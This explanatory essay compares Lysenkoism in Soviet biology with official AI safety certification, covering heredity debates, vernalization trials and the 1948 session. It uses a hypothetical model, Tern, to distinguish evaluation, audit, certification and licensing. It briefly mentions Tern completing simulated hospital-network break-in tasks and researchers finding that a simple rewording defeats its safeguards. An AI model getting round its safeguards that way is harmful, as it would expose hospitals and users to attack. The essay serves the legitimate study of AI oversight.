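# Lysenkoism as a Precedent for Official AI Safety Certification

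## What was Lysenkoism, and what is an AI safety certificate?

Lysenkoism was a doctrine of heredity and the political campaign that imposed it on Soviet biology between the 1930s and the 1960s. Its author, Trofim Lysenko (1898–1976), was an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family. He held that farmers could change the heredity of their crops by changing the conditions in which the crops grew. Most Soviet geneticists thought he was wrong, but in August 1948 the Soviet leadership ended the argument by making his biology the only permitted kind. An AI safety certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body that an AI system, or the company behind it, meets a set standard. In both cases an authority endorses a technical judgment, and other people may then stop looking at the evidence for it. Certification is far milder than Lysenkoism, however, and the similarity may not go much further.

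### Two accounts of heredity

Mendelian genetics takes its name from Gregor Mendel, a nineteenth-century monk who bred peas and counted the results. If a gardener crosses a pure purple-flowered pea with a pure white-flowered one, all the offspring have purple flowers. If those offspring then pollinate themselves, about a quarter of the next generation has white flowers. Mendel found the same three-to-one ratio in all seven traits he studied.

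*The dominant findings of a recessive man*, a paper on Mendel's work, sets out the arithmetic behind the usual explanation. Suppose a plant has white flowers only when every hereditary unit it carries for flower colour is of the white kind, and each unit that a hybrid's offspring receives has a one-in-two chance of being white. With n units, the chance of a white-flowered plant is (½)ⁿ. The observed share is ¼, so n must be 2, one unit from each parent. Later biologists named the units genes and located them on the chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in a cell's nucleus.

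The German biologist August Weismann also argued that hereditary material passes down through the reproductive cells, and that what happens to the rest of the body during life does not change it. New variations arise, but they don't tend to go in the direction a farmer would like. On this view, chilling a wheat seed may alter how that plant grows, but its descendants will be the same wheat as before. Anyone who wants better wheat has to cross varieties, grow the offspring and select the best, which takes years.

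Lysenko denied nearly all of it. In *Soviet Biology* (1950), the English text of his address to the 1948 session, he called the inheritance of acquired characters "possible and necessary". He held that there was no separate hereditary substance, and so no genes in Mendel's sense. Every particle of a living body had heredity, which he defined as the body's need for certain conditions and its way of responding to them. If a grower changed the conditions at the right moment, he argued, the plant's metabolism would change, and its offspring would come to need the new conditions. His standard example was spring cereal, which he said would become winter cereal after two or three generations of cold treatment. He accepted that chromosomes existed and played a part in sexual reproduction, but he denied that they had a special role in heredity.

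Lysenko's followers called this Michurinist biology, after the fruit breeder Ivan Michurin, who had recently died. Michurin's main ideas had nothing in common with Lysenko's, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), a history of the 1948 session and its background.

The doctrine also covered species. Charles Darwin had made competition between members of the same species a driving force of evolution. Lysenko argued instead that members of a species help one another and that struggle occurs only between different species, and he applied this view to practical work such as planting forests on the steppe. He also believed that one species could suddenly turn into another. Durum wheat has 28 chromosomes and common bread wheat has 42, yet he reported that a few years of autumn sowing turned durum into bread wheat with no intermediate forms. In an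 article for the journal *Agrobiologia*, Lysenko (1950) reported that searchers had found more than 200 grains of rye growing in ears of wheat, in districts where rye was already a common contaminant of the wheat crop.

An experiment could check these claims, and Lysenko presented one at the 1948 session. He had grafted a tomato variety with ordinary leaves and yellow fruit onto a variety with potato-like leaves and red fruit, then sown seed from the red-fruited partner. Most of the seedlings resembled that partner, but six had ordinary leaves, and some of those six bore yellow fruit. He argued that since a graft transfers no chromosomes, heredity must travel in the sap. The botanist Petr Zhukovsky had suspected accidental cross-pollination. Lysenko answered that a cross between these varieties always gives red fruit in the first generation, which is true and follows Mendel's rule about dominant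 traits. But the yellow-fruited partner had ordinary leaves, so a few of its seeds in the wrong packet would also have produced such yellow-fruited plants. In describing the trial, Lysenko gave no total for the seedlings and mentioned no ungrafted plants for comparison.

Even so, the inheritance of acquired traits was not a disreputable idea in its day. Borinskaya and colleagues point out that some biologists outside the Soviet Union also believed in it, although few of them would have thought Lysenko's work good enough to explain his career. Settling the tomato question required somebody who did not work for Lysenko to repeat the graft, and that became harder over the following years.

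### From vernalization to the fall of Khrushchev

Lysenko made his name in the late 1920s with vernalization, which the historian Lewis Siegelbaum describes in *Lysenkoism in Biology* as applying cold and moisture to seeds before planting. The treatment makes a plant flower earlier; Lysenko promised that it would also greatly increase harvests. He became president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences (the Lenin Academy) in 1938. A year later he was still publicly debating Nikolai Vavilov, the plant scientist who had been the academy's first president, at a conference. According to *Genetics in the Soviet Union*, a collection of the conference's speeches, 53 scientists presented their positions there. The authorities arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in early 1943. Borinskaya and colleagues record that universities nevertheless kept teaching genetics,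 and biologists kept criticising Lysenko, until the Lenin Academy's session of August 1948. Joseph Stalin, who had approved the session, died in 1953, but his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, also supported Lysenko. Lysenko lost the government's backing only when the Communist Party's Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964.

### One model, four kinds of judgment

People often use "evaluation", "audit", "certification" and "licensing" interchangeably, but a hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. Suppose a company named Halden has built Tern, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time). Halden's customers will include hospitals, and the worry is that Tern could help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network.

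Halden's engineers begin with an evaluation. They set Tern 100 break-in tasks on a practice network, and it completes 40. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models and systems, or of the organisations that run them, so an outside laboratory with access to Tern could do the same work. The score of 40 is a measurement, not a pass or a fail. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction for ordinary goods. A test produces information about a product, and stating that the product meets its requirements is a separate act. Tern can fail only if somebody has already set a limit. Halden has promised in its safety policy to hold back any model that completes more than 30 tasks.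 It adds safeguards, repeats the test, gets a score of 12 and announces that Tern is within the limit. Had the score stayed at 40, Halden alone would have decided whether to delay the release or rewrite the policy.

An audit covers the company as well as the model. Outside examiners read Halden's test logs, interview its staff and compare what they find with Halden's public claims, its own policy, and any laws or industry standards that apply. They might discover that the engineers ran the second test on a different version of Tern from the one on sale. They would then issue an adverse finding, which Halden's board would read in full and the public might read in summary. Halden can keep selling Tern unless a contract or law attaches a penalty to the finding.

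An audit's value depends on what the auditors can see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on the company's word at the lower levels but could rule out deliberate deception at the highest. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels to be neither technically nor organisationally feasible. They also observed that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information, which could undermine the independence that makes these assessments valuable.

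To certify Tern, a body independent of both Halden and its customers reviews the evidence and states that Tern fulfils a set of written requirements. If Halden signed such a statement itself, Carnahan and Phelps would call it a supplier's declaration. The assurance either statement gives depends on what the requirements cover. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but ignores the heating element, and so gives no assurance that the pot is safe. A standard that covered Tern's written answers but ignored its ability to run programs would likewise give no assurance that Tern is safe.

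Certifiers can approve a company's management system, meaning its procedures for handling risk, or a product. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends joint schemes that would issue both kinds of certificate, and cites ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as an example of the management kind. A company with excellent procedures can still produce a dangerous model, and a hospital that sees the word "certified" in a press release may not ask whether the certifier examined the company's procedures or the model.

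If Tern falls short, the certifier withholds the certificate, or withdraws it after a later check. Later checks matter more for AI than for coffee pots because the product keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Halden may still sell Tern without a certificate to any customer who does not require one. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data project, reproduces the international definition, which includes a note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any legal guarantee.

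Under a licensing rule, Halden may not legally release Tern without a government's permission. A public authority judges the model against a standard set by law, but it need not do the technical work itself. In the United States, for example, radio transmitters must be certified by private bodies that the Federal Communications Commission has approved, so a private certifier's opinion has legal force. A government could treat AI the same way. Tern's certificate would then become an official assessment, meaning a technical judgment to which a state gives legal or political force. Lysenko's biology acquired that status in 1948. Governments already assess some frontier models, but the legal effects of these assessments vary widely.

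### How an official judgment can displace other tests

There is a good case for official assessments. Without outside scrutiny, hospitals would have only Halden's word that Tern is safe, and companies have a poor record of assessing their own products. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

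The danger is that an official assessment can displace independent testing, which is testing by people whose jobs, funding and access do not depend on the result. Displacement occurs when the official assessment causes such tests to stop or go unpublished, or leads people to ignore them. Little is lost at first if the official assessment is right, but if it is wrong, the tests that would have exposed the mistake are missing or ignored.

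A government can forbid the other tests. Borinskaya and colleagues describe how, after the 1948 session, Soviet ministries ordered laboratories to close, and textbooks and geneticists' mutant strains were destroyed. For Tern, the equivalent would be a law against probing the model without a permit. Such a law might have a respectable motive, since criminals could also use a published method for getting past Tern's safeguards.

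Independent testers can lose their jobs, funding or access even when their work is legal. After Vavilov's arrest, the new head of his plant institute dismissed virtually all of his followers, although genetics was still legal. In the invented case, Halden might give early access only to the government's chosen assessor, while charities and research councils see no reason to pay for a second opinion. A university team would be allowed to test Tern before its release but would have no access to it. Vernalization was easier to test independently, since anybody with a field and cold water could try it on wheat.

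Tests may also go ahead without anyone in authority acting on them. Suppose the university team does get access after release, finds that a simple rewording defeats Tern's safeguards, and publishes the result. The hospital's purchasing office has a certificate on file and buys Tern anyway. The nearest early Soviet parallel dates from November 1929, when four leading plant scientists called in an agricultural newspaper for comprehensive testing of vernalization before farms adopted it widely. The authorities ignored the advice and in 1931 ordered immediate use of the technique. The parallel is imperfect because they ignored a request for tests, whereas the hospital had a finished result, and because Lysenko's doctrine was not yet official. Officials desperate for grain might have ignored cautious scientists even without an official doctrine. Showing displacement requires evidence that the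 official assessment was the cause.

The three forms also leave different traces. A ban usually appears in a published order, and ignored results stay in print, where later readers can find them. Starving research of funds leaves very little behind, because an experiment that nobody could afford to run has no record. Anyone who looks only for bans will therefore miss much of the problem.

Which of these caused the damage in the Soviet Union, and was the 1948 ban the decisive step or only the last one? Which of them could happen to AI testing in a country where nobody goes to prison for publishing an unfavorable result?

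## What did field trials and statistics show about Lysenko's claims before 1948?

Until 1948 Soviet scientists could still test Lysenko's claims, and several published their results. Their work supported some of his claims about how cold affects young plants, but not his promise that vernalization would raise harvests across the country. The pea counts he defended as evidence against Mendel actually fit Mendel's law. Lysenko still continued to gain influence. The government had put his method into use before anyone had tested it properly, and officials then trusted farms' reports of success over controlled experiments.

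### What Lysenko got right

Winter wheat needs a period of cold before it can flower. Farmers sow it in autumn, and it forms ears the following summer. If they sow it in spring, it puts out leaves but forms no ears before autumn. Lysenko argued that a seed can get its cold as soon as it begins to sprout, so a grower could moisten winter wheat, chill it indoors and sow it in spring. The crop would then ripen that summer without facing the frosts that might have killed it.

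Lysenko came to the idea while working with peas. In 1925 he joined a breeding station in Azerbaijan, where cotton took all the summer irrigation water, so he looked for legumes that could grow over the mild winter. According to Zhivotovsky (2014), in *Неизвестный Лысенко* ("The Unknown Lysenko"), he sowed several peas before winter, and the first to ripen was Victoria, which was not normally an early variety. Lysenko's explanation was that Victoria needed more cold than the other peas but went through the rest of its development faster. On his account, the long cold stage delayed Victoria when it was sown in spring, but after a winter in the ground all the varieties had completed that stage, so Victoria ripened first.

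Lysenko used such trials to build a general theory, which *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017) calls "phasic development". Under this theory, a plant passes through stages in a fixed order and must finish one before it begins the next. Temperature governs the first stage and light the second. Lysenko also separated development from growth, since a plant can put on weight for months without getting any closer to flowering.

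Zhivotovsky, who wrote his book in Lysenko's defence, treats the theory as a breakthrough, but Lysenko had predecessors. Borinskaya and colleagues note that John Klippart in the United States and Efim Grachev in Russia studied vernalization in the nineteenth century, and Gustav Gassner did in Germany early in the twentieth. Even by Zhivotovsky's account, Gassner had concluded by 1918 that winter cereals need cold early in life. Lysenko's narrower contribution was working out to chill the sprouting seed. The physiology was still good enough to interest scientists abroad, and plant physiologists continue to use the word "vernalization".

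Earlier flowering is not evidence for Lysenko's further claims that the treatment increased harvests and changed heredity. A crop can flower early and yield less, and a treated wheat plant can still produce seeds that need the cold treatment themselves. None of the earlier researchers had seen the treatment raise yields.

### Why Vavilov supported him

Nikolai Vavilov, who later became Lysenko's chief opponent, was one of his most useful early supporters. Vavilov's expeditions had brought back crop plants from all over the world, and he wanted to use vernalization to make them flower at the same time so that breeders could cross them. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, he reported excitedly on Lysenko's work to the International Genetics Congress in Ithaca, New York, in 1932.

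In his 1935 survey *Советское научное растениеводство* ("Soviet Scientific Plant Growing"), Vavilov described the results his institute and Lysenko's had achieved with vernalization. They had grown winter barleys from countries as far south as Algeria and Egypt near Leningrad. Winter usually killed these barleys if they were sown in autumn, and they formed no ears if sown in spring. After vernalization, all of them ripened, and some yielded more than the best Soviet spring varieties. An Algerian winter barley ripened beyond the Arctic Circle.

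This was strong evidence, because the untreated barley failed completely and the difference was clear without statistics. But a breeder needs only a few plants to survive and flower. For a farmer who already grows a suitable wheat, the treatment has to raise the yield of a whole field by enough to pay for the extra work.

Vavilov also endorsed the claim about farms. He wrote that the method was undoubtedly of enormous practical importance, and that wheat trials on collective and state farms between 1932 and 1934 had shown higher yields. He may have been under some pressure, because after the famine of 1932–1933 the Soviet agriculture minister, Iakov Iakovlev, had told him to give Lysenko full assistance. Borinskaya and colleagues nevertheless think that he acted in good faith. The historian Nils Roll-Hansen (2010) writes in *A lesson from Lysenkoism?* that Vavilov was still vigorously defending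 Lysenko in scientific debates in the summer of 1935. The country's leading plant scientist therefore helped to make Lysenko's reputation, so politicians did not simply force an obvious fraud on unwilling experts from the start.

### From a promising idea to a million hectares

The four specialists who asked for comprehensive testing in November 1929 all thought vernalization was promising. Petr Lisitsyn and Nikolai Tulaikov were expert breeders, Andrei Sapegin was a geneticist and breeder, and Nikolai Maksimov was a plant physiologist. A serious test would have compared treated and untreated seed of the same variety in many districts over several seasons, because a method that helps in a dry year in Ukraine may do nothing in a wet year in Siberia.

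Officials did not want to wait several seasons. Forced collectivization, grain seizures and drought had wrecked Soviet farming, and about six million people died in the famine of 1932–1933. Geneticists offered to produce new crop varieties in four or five years, while Lysenko offered to do it in two or three. Ukraine's agriculture minister, Aleksandr Shlikhter, was already promoting vernalization as a miracle method, and it spread quickly after the order of 1931. By 1934, according to Vavilov's survey, farms were using it on about a million hectares.

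Chilling a tray of seeds in a laboratory is easy, but a collective farm had to moisten and cool enough seed for whole fields, then sow it in good condition. Borinskaya and colleagues write that by 1935 the method had proved unrealistically laborious and sometimes harmful, because it reduced germination rates. Any benefit from earlier ripening first had to make up for the lost seedlings.

In February 1935 Lysenko told a congress of collective farmers that there was a class struggle over vernalization, and that "a class enemy is always an enemy, whether a scientist or not". Aleksandrov (1993), in *Трудные годы советской биологии* ("Difficult Years of Soviet Biology"), quotes the speech from the newspaper *Pravda*. Critics who had asked for more data now had to consider whether doing so would make them look like class enemies.

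### Farm questionnaires and variety plots

Vavilov reported good results from the farms in the same year that, according to Borinskaya and colleagues, the method had failed. How Lysenko's side gathered evidence may explain much of the difference. It relied heavily on questionnaires that collective farms filled in. Aleksandrov, a biologist who lived through these events, recalls that hundreds of farms took part in confirming Lysenko's discoveries. He writes that most of Lysenko's followers had no idea of strict controls, adequate repetition or statistical significance, and that Lysenko himself taught that believing in a result was the main condition for getting it. Aleksandrov opposed Lysenko, which may have biased his account, but the questionnaires could have misled everyone even if every farm had told the truth.

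Suppose that 1,000 farms try vernalization and that it has no effect at all. Each farm compares a treated field with an untreated one. The two fields differ in soil, weeds and drainage, so the treated field does better on some farms and worse on others. Let these differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 15%, which means that about two-thirds of the farms see a difference of less than 15% in either direction. About 500 farms see a gain. If only those farms reply, the average gain they report is

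15% × √(2/π) ≈ 12%,

where √(2/π), or about 0.8, is the average of the positive half of a standard bell curve. A useless treatment now appears to add an eighth to the harvest.

Sending out more questionnaires makes the mistake more convincing. With 500 replies, the usual margin of error around the 12% is less than one percentage point, and with 5,000 it is smaller still. A harmful treatment can also appear to work. If vernalization cut yields by 5%, about 37% of farms would still see a gain by chance, and those gains would average about 10%. If the treatment does nothing and half of the disappointed farms reply along with all the pleased ones, the bias is smaller, but the average reported gain is still about 4%.

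Soviet farms had good reasons not to report losses. The head of a collective farm who reported one was telling the authorities either that a method they had ordered did not work or that the farm had carried it out badly. The choice of field could also have biased the results. A farm that planted its treated seed on its best land would have reported a real difference in yield but attributed it to the wrong cause. Getting reports from every farm would not have corrected that error.

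The Soviet Union already had a better way to test crops, a state network run by Vavilov's institute to find out which varieties each district should sow. In 1935 the network had 192 plots and covered about 100 crops and 2,000 varieties. Staff followed the same method and programme across the country every year, and central institutes analysed the results. The tests measured quality as well as yield, including how well a wheat milled and baked. Several regions were building a second tier of plots on the same lines.

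Such plots avoid the questionnaire's main fault because somebody chooses them before the season and records every result. If all 192 had compared treated with untreated wheat, with the same 15% scatter as in the example, the standard error of the average would have been 15% ÷ √192, or about 1.1%. That is small enough to clearly distinguish a true gain of 12% from no gain. The real precision would have been lower because neighbouring plots share the same weather, but repeating the trial over several years would have removed much of this problem.

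Petr Konstantinov, Petr Lisitsyn and Doncho Kostov published variety-plot trials of vernalization in the mid-1930s, and their results contradicted Lysenko's promises of higher yields. These critics did not fit well into the contrast Lysenko liked to draw between his own practical work and the theories of academic geneticists. According to Vavilov's survey, Konstantinov's breeding station produced valuable durum wheats, and Lisitsyn was responsible for the first state seed farm, founded in 1922. Kostov was a geneticist from abroad who had helped to produce fertile hybrids between tobacco species. Lisitsyn had also been one of the four who called for tests in 1929, and officials could have had the results before they gave the order.

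A testing network with an excellent method can still depend on who appoints its director. The institute that ran the 1935 plots lost its independence. Vavilov lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy that year, and after his arrest in 1940 the institute passed to Iohann Eichfeld, a former student of his who had sided with Lysenko.

### The practice criterion

Farm reports counted for more than the experimental plots, perhaps partly because of what Soviet Marxists called the practice criterion, the idea that success in practice is the test of whether a theory is true. In agriculture this came to mean that success on collective farms outranked the results of a controlled experiment.

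A technique meant to feed people does eventually have to be tried on ordinary farms. Trained staff look after a research plot better than a hard-pressed farm looks after its fields, so a method can work at a research station and fail everywhere else. Vernalization may have been such a method, because it needed so much labour. But a harvest on an ordinary farm is evidence only if there is something to compare it with, and a comparison that accounts for soil, weather and selective reporting is a controlled experiment.

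Roll-Hansen's explanation of Lysenko's rise centres on the practice criterion. He argues that Marxist theory questioned any basic distinction between facts and values and treated political practice as a guide for science. He suggests that this encouraged wishful thinking among scientists as well as politicians, in a research system that had grown very quickly and could not maintain the usual standards for appointments. On this account, the leadership sincerely believed that Lysenko was right and expected the rest of the world to eventually agree.

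Vavilov's survey partly fits this picture. He wrote that practice had begun to overtake theory and was making more and more demands on it, and he gave this as a reason to expand research. But a Soviet official writing in 1935 had little choice about using such phrases. His enthusiasm for the farm results is better evidence, because he ran the variety plots himself and knew what a careful trial looked like.

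The practice criterion cannot be the whole explanation, though. If officials had applied it consistently, the failure of vernalization on farms should have ruined Lysenko by 1935 or soon after. *Why dogma into science won't go*, a Times Higher Education review of Roll-Hansen's book, notes that Lysenko's influence kept growing while the evidence of practical benefit grew weaker. Officials seem to have rewarded promises and reports of success rather than actual gains in grain production.

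Aleksandrov writes that Lysenko's methods were applied immediately over huge areas, without proper trials or regard for local conditions. When one failed, Lysenko and his followers covered up the failure with false data and a new proposal that promised even more. Vernalization gave way to the rapid breeding of new varieties and to schemes such as planting potatoes in summer in the south. Judging any of these fairly took several harvests, and by then officials were considering the next proposal.

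Geneticists criticised Lysenko's claims at a large public debate on genetics and breeding that the Lenin Academy held in December 1936, and again at one that the philosophical journal *Under the Banner of Marxism* organised in October 1939. Aleksandrov thinks their way of arguing was no match for that of their opponents, who answered data with accusations about ideology and loyalty. *Genetics in the Soviet Union* names Vavilov and Lysenko as the main opponents in the 1939 debate. The two were far from equal by then, because Lysenko ran the academy that Vavilov had once led.

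### Ermolaeva's peas

Mendel's law could be tested with only peas and arithmetic, while the evidence on yields depended on weather, labour and the honesty of farm reports. In 1939 N. I. Ermolaeva repeated some of Mendel's experiments and concluded in the journal *Yarovizatsiya* ("Vernalization") that his three-to-one ratio was false. *A.N. Kolmogorov's defence of Mendelism*, by Stark and Seneta, reprints her counts and checks them.

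Ermolaeva crossed pure lines of peas, let the hybrids pollinate themselves and treated the offspring of each hybrid plant as one family. She recorded the colour of the seed coat, where greyish-brown is dominant over white, and the colour of the seed leaves inside the pea, where yellow is dominant over green. Under Mendel's law, each offspring has a 75% chance of showing the dominant colour. In many of her families the share that did was well above or below 75%, and she took this to mean that there was no constant ratio.

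But a three-in-four chance does not produce exactly 75% in every family, just as ten coin tosses do not always produce five heads. In a family of n offspring, the expected number with the dominant colour is ¾n, and the standard deviation is √(n × ¾ × ¼). For 100 offspring, the expected number is 75 and the standard deviation is √18.75, or about 4.3. Roughly two-thirds of such families should therefore have between 71 and 79 offspring with the dominant colour, and a few should have as few as 66 or as many as 84. A statistician would have suspected invented figures if every family had exactly 75.

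Ermolaeva's families were much smaller than 100, which made the scatter larger. Half of her seed-coat families had fewer than 12 plants. In a family of 12, the expected number is 9 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so a count of 7, or 58%, is ordinary. She also judged agreement very strictly. The first group in her table of seed-leaf colours had 157 yellow and 44 green, which is 78% yellow, and she marked it as inconsistent with Mendel. The expected number of yellows was about 151 and the standard deviation about 6, so her count was only about one standard deviation too high.

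The geneticist Aleksandr Serebrovsky showed her article to Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of modern probability theory. Kolmogorov measured how far each family was from 75% in units of its own standard deviation, which put large and small families on the same scale. If Mendel was right, about 68% of families should lie within one unit and 32% should lie further out. He published the comparison in 1940:

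| Trait | Families | Within one standard deviation | Further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-coat and flower colour | 98 | 66 (67%) | 32 (33%) |
| Seed-leaf colour | 123 | 85 (69%) | 38 (31%) |
| Expected under Mendel's law | | 68% | 32% |

The scatter that Ermolaeva offered as a refutation was almost exactly what the law predicts. Kolmogorov remarked that it was strange to treat a large share of families beyond one standard deviation as disproof, and he called her data a "new brilliant confirmation" of Mendel's laws. He also used his own 1933 test, which compares the whole spread of results with the expected bell curve to determine whether chance could explain the largest gap between them. He found no significant disagreement for either trait.

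Kolmogorov's conclusion was right, but Stark and Seneta found that he overstated the evidence for it. His test assumes measurements that can take any value, but Ermolaeva's data were whole-number counts, and many of her families were too small for the bell curve to approximate them well. He also did not check her data for mistakes. One family had 17 plants, all with the recessive colour. The chance of that from a true hybrid is (¼)¹⁷, or about one in 17 billion, so the parent was almost certainly not a hybrid. Another family had 50 yellow seeds and no green ones, which should happen less than once in a million families.

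Stark and Seneta repeated the analysis with a different method, the chi-squared test, which adds up the squared deviations. They used only families of at least 20 and left out the family with 50 yellow seeds. If Mendel's law holds, the chance of a total deviation at least as large as the one they found is 9% for seed coats and 11% for seed leaves. Statisticians conventionally doubt a hypothesis when that figure is below 5%, so these results gave no strong reason to doubt Mendel's law.

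The result for seed leaves depends on leaving out one family. With that family's 50 yellow seeds put back, the figure falls from 11% to about 1%, which would count as evidence against the law. Leaving them out is reasonable, since a pea plant of the wrong parentage is a far more likely explanation than a coincidence of that size. But having to leave them out means Ermolaeva's experiment was too careless to confirm Mendel brilliantly. The stronger evidence for the three-to-one ratio came from the many other experiments, before and after hers, that found it.

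Lysenko published a reply the same year. He repeated Ermolaeva's argument that the results varied too much to come from a single underlying ratio, which did not answer Kolmogorov's calculation. Ernst Kolman, a Marxist philosopher who wrote on mathematics, made a better point in a supporting note. He argued, quoting a textbook by the probability theorist Sergei Bernstein, that data compatible with a theory do not prove it, because they may be compatible with other theories too. He also noticed that the seed-leaf families tended slightly towards too few yellows. Stark and Seneta accept this, although they found no such tendency in the seed coats.

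Kolman was right that results compatible with Mendel's theory do not prove it. But Ermolaeva had claimed that her pea results refuted the theory, and Kolmogorov only had to show that they were compatible with it to defeat that claim. Lysenko's side had no rival theory that predicted a particular amount of scatter, so there was no alternative to test against the three-to-one ratio. The obvious next step was to repeat the experiment with larger families and better control over the parent plants.

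All three papers appeared in the journal of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Kolmogorov sat on its editorial committee. In the first half of 1940, a Soviet mathematician could still argue in the country's leading scientific journal that Lysenko's side had misread its own data. Lysenko submitted Kolman's note on 2 July, and the authorities arrested Vavilov in August.

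## How did the 1948 decision make one assessment the only permitted one?

Stalin settled the dispute over heredity privately, before the Lenin Academy met to debate it. In July 1948 he edited Lysenko's report by hand. Lysenko read it to the Academy, eight scientists defended genetics in the debate, and at the end Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had already approved the report. Within three weeks officials were taking posts, laboratories and journals away from geneticists. Their orders contained little about experiments, but took away the people, rooms and breeding stocks needed to run them. Few scientists resisted openly, since they all knew that Vavilov had been arrested and had died in prison.

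### Arrests before the war

In June 1939 Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained about Vavilov to the head of the government, Viacheslav Molotov. They called Vavilov's public remarks anti-Soviet and accused him and other geneticists of trying to make the country look as if it persecuted science. Borinskaya and colleagues believe this complaint led to Vavilov's arrest in August 1940. The historian Zhores Medvedev (2003), in *Stalin och Lysenko*, adds that the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest body, had twice discussed criticisms of Vavilov without reaching a decision.

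The police planned Vavilov's arrest so that few people would notice it. On 18 July the agriculture minister signed an order sending him to collect plants in western Ukraine. Once he had left Leningrad, the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, asked Molotov for permission to arrest him, and officers seized him in the countryside with almost no witnesses. Neither Stalin nor Lysenko signed any of the papers. A court sentenced Vavilov to death in 1941 and later changed the sentence to 20 years in prison, where he starved.

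During the terror, between 1936 and 1938, the authorities shot 12 of the Lenin Academy's 52 full members on false charges. In April 1937 Lysenko complained to the academy's governing board that its leaders gave his work poor support, and soon afterwards the authorities shot the academy's president, Aleksandr Muralov, and two deputies. The timing does not prove that the complaint led to their deaths, because the police were arresting people in every profession. At Vavilov's plant institute, at least 10 leading researchers were shot or died in prison, and another 12 spent many years in prison or exile.

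These deaths made later threats believable, though they did not end the argument. A university head who dismissed a geneticist in 1948 did not need to mention prison. Iurii Polianskii, a biologist who lost his post at Leningrad University that year, recalled in 1987 that people feared for themselves less than they feared breaking under torture and incriminating their friends.

### The critics gain ground

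Lysenko's position weakened after the war. In July 1945 the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the country's main scientific body, elected Vavilov's younger brother Sergei, a physicist, as its president. Stalin had the final say over the post, so many scientists took the election as a sign that the persecution was over. That December the academy's leaders objected to Lysenko joining its governing board. Biologists and plant breeders sent the Central Committee letters about his intolerance of criticism. Lysenko also denied that members of the same species compete with each other, which brought Darwin's defenders into the dispute alongside the geneticists. Biologists attacked his views at conferences at Moscow State University in November 1947 and February 1948.

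In a letter of 27 October 1947, Lysenko asked Stalin for administrative measures against geneticists, whose theory he said served racism in the West and did nothing for farming. Much of the letter concerned branched wheat, a variety with unusually large ears that Stalin had given him to test in late 1946. According to Medvedev, the first harvest yielded 500 kilograms per hectare at Odessa, half the regional average, and frost destroyed the whole crop near Omsk.

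Stalin answered four days later. He blamed the choice of sites, saying that Odessa was too dry and Moscow had too little sun, and recommended the country around Kiev. The suggestion was reasonable and a trial could have tested it, but it also let him dismiss the bad harvest as evidence against the wheat. He gave no reasons for supporting the theory, writing that Michurin's view was the only scientific one and that people who denied the inheritance of acquired traits did not deserve a long discussion. He had therefore made up his mind nine months before the Lenin Academy met.

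Few people knew this, and some Party officials continued to side with the critics. One was Yuri Zhdanov, a young chemist who ran the Central Committee's science department and whose father, Andrei, was the Politburo member responsible for ideology. On 10 April 1948 he criticised Lysenko in a lecture to regional Party officials. He told them he was giving only his own opinion, but Lysenko feared they would treat it as an instruction. Lysenko complained to Stalin, waited a month without an answer, and then offered to resign as president of the Lenin Academy. Only the top leadership could release him from such an important post, so the dispute went to the Politburo.

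Medvedev quotes two witnesses to what Stalin said there. Dmitrii Shepilov, the official who had approved the lecture, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin wanted to punish somebody as an example and told the Politburo to support Lysenko and "crush our own Morganists". Morganists were followers of Thomas Hunt Morgan, the American geneticist whose work on fruit flies had tied genes to chromosomes. Viacheslav Malyshev, a deputy head of the government, wrote in his diary that Stalin told a meeting on 31 May that the Party had no room for personal opinions, only for its own. According to the diary, Stalin also said that Lysenko had made mistakes as a scientist and needed supervision, but that destroying him would help his opponents. A diary is usually better evidence than memoirs, and Malyshev's suggests that Stalin protected Lysenko without thinking him infallible.

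Yuri Zhdanov backed down before the session opened. In a letter to Stalin dated 10 July (*Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee*, 1948), he called himself an "ardent Michurinist" and blamed his mistakes on inexperience.

Historians disagree about Stalin's motives. Shepilov thought that Beria and Georgy Malenkov had used the affair to bring down their rival, Andrei Zhdanov. Medvedev accepts that they profited from it but gives more weight to Stalin's own belief in the inheritance of acquired traits. Stalin grew lemons in a greenhouse outside Moscow and ordered lemon groves in Crimea, where frost killed the trees. Borinskaya and colleagues point to the Cold War and to a postwar famine that killed about two million people, for which the government needed someone to blame. These explanations could all be true together, even if Stalin never looked at the evidence on heredity.

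### How Stalin edited the report

Andrei Zhdanov had first planned a Party directive on biology. Shepilov and the philosopher Mark Mitin were to present a report to a meeting of leading scientists and philosophers, which would then approve the directive. Stalin rejected this plan because he wanted Lysenko to give the report, and at a scientific conference.

Stalin chose to have the Lenin Academy's president give a report, followed by a debate and a resolution, instead of issuing a directive. This would make the decision look like the verdict of scientists, whereas a directive would have been an open ruling by politicians. Kojevnikov (1996), a historian of Soviet science, writes that Soviet practice separated the questions that experts were competent to decide from those that politicians were competent to decide. That convention may be why Stalin had a scientific body reach a conclusion he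 had already chosen.

To secure the votes, the government also appointed 35 new full members of the Lenin Academy on 15 July, choosing them from a list of Lysenko's supporters without the usual election. The session's official record, *О положении в биологической науке* (1948) ("On the Situation in Biological Science"), counts 47 full members taking part. If all 35 new members attended, they made up about three-quarters of that number. Sergei Vavilov received no notice of the session, nor did many of Lysenko's opponents within the Lenin Academy.

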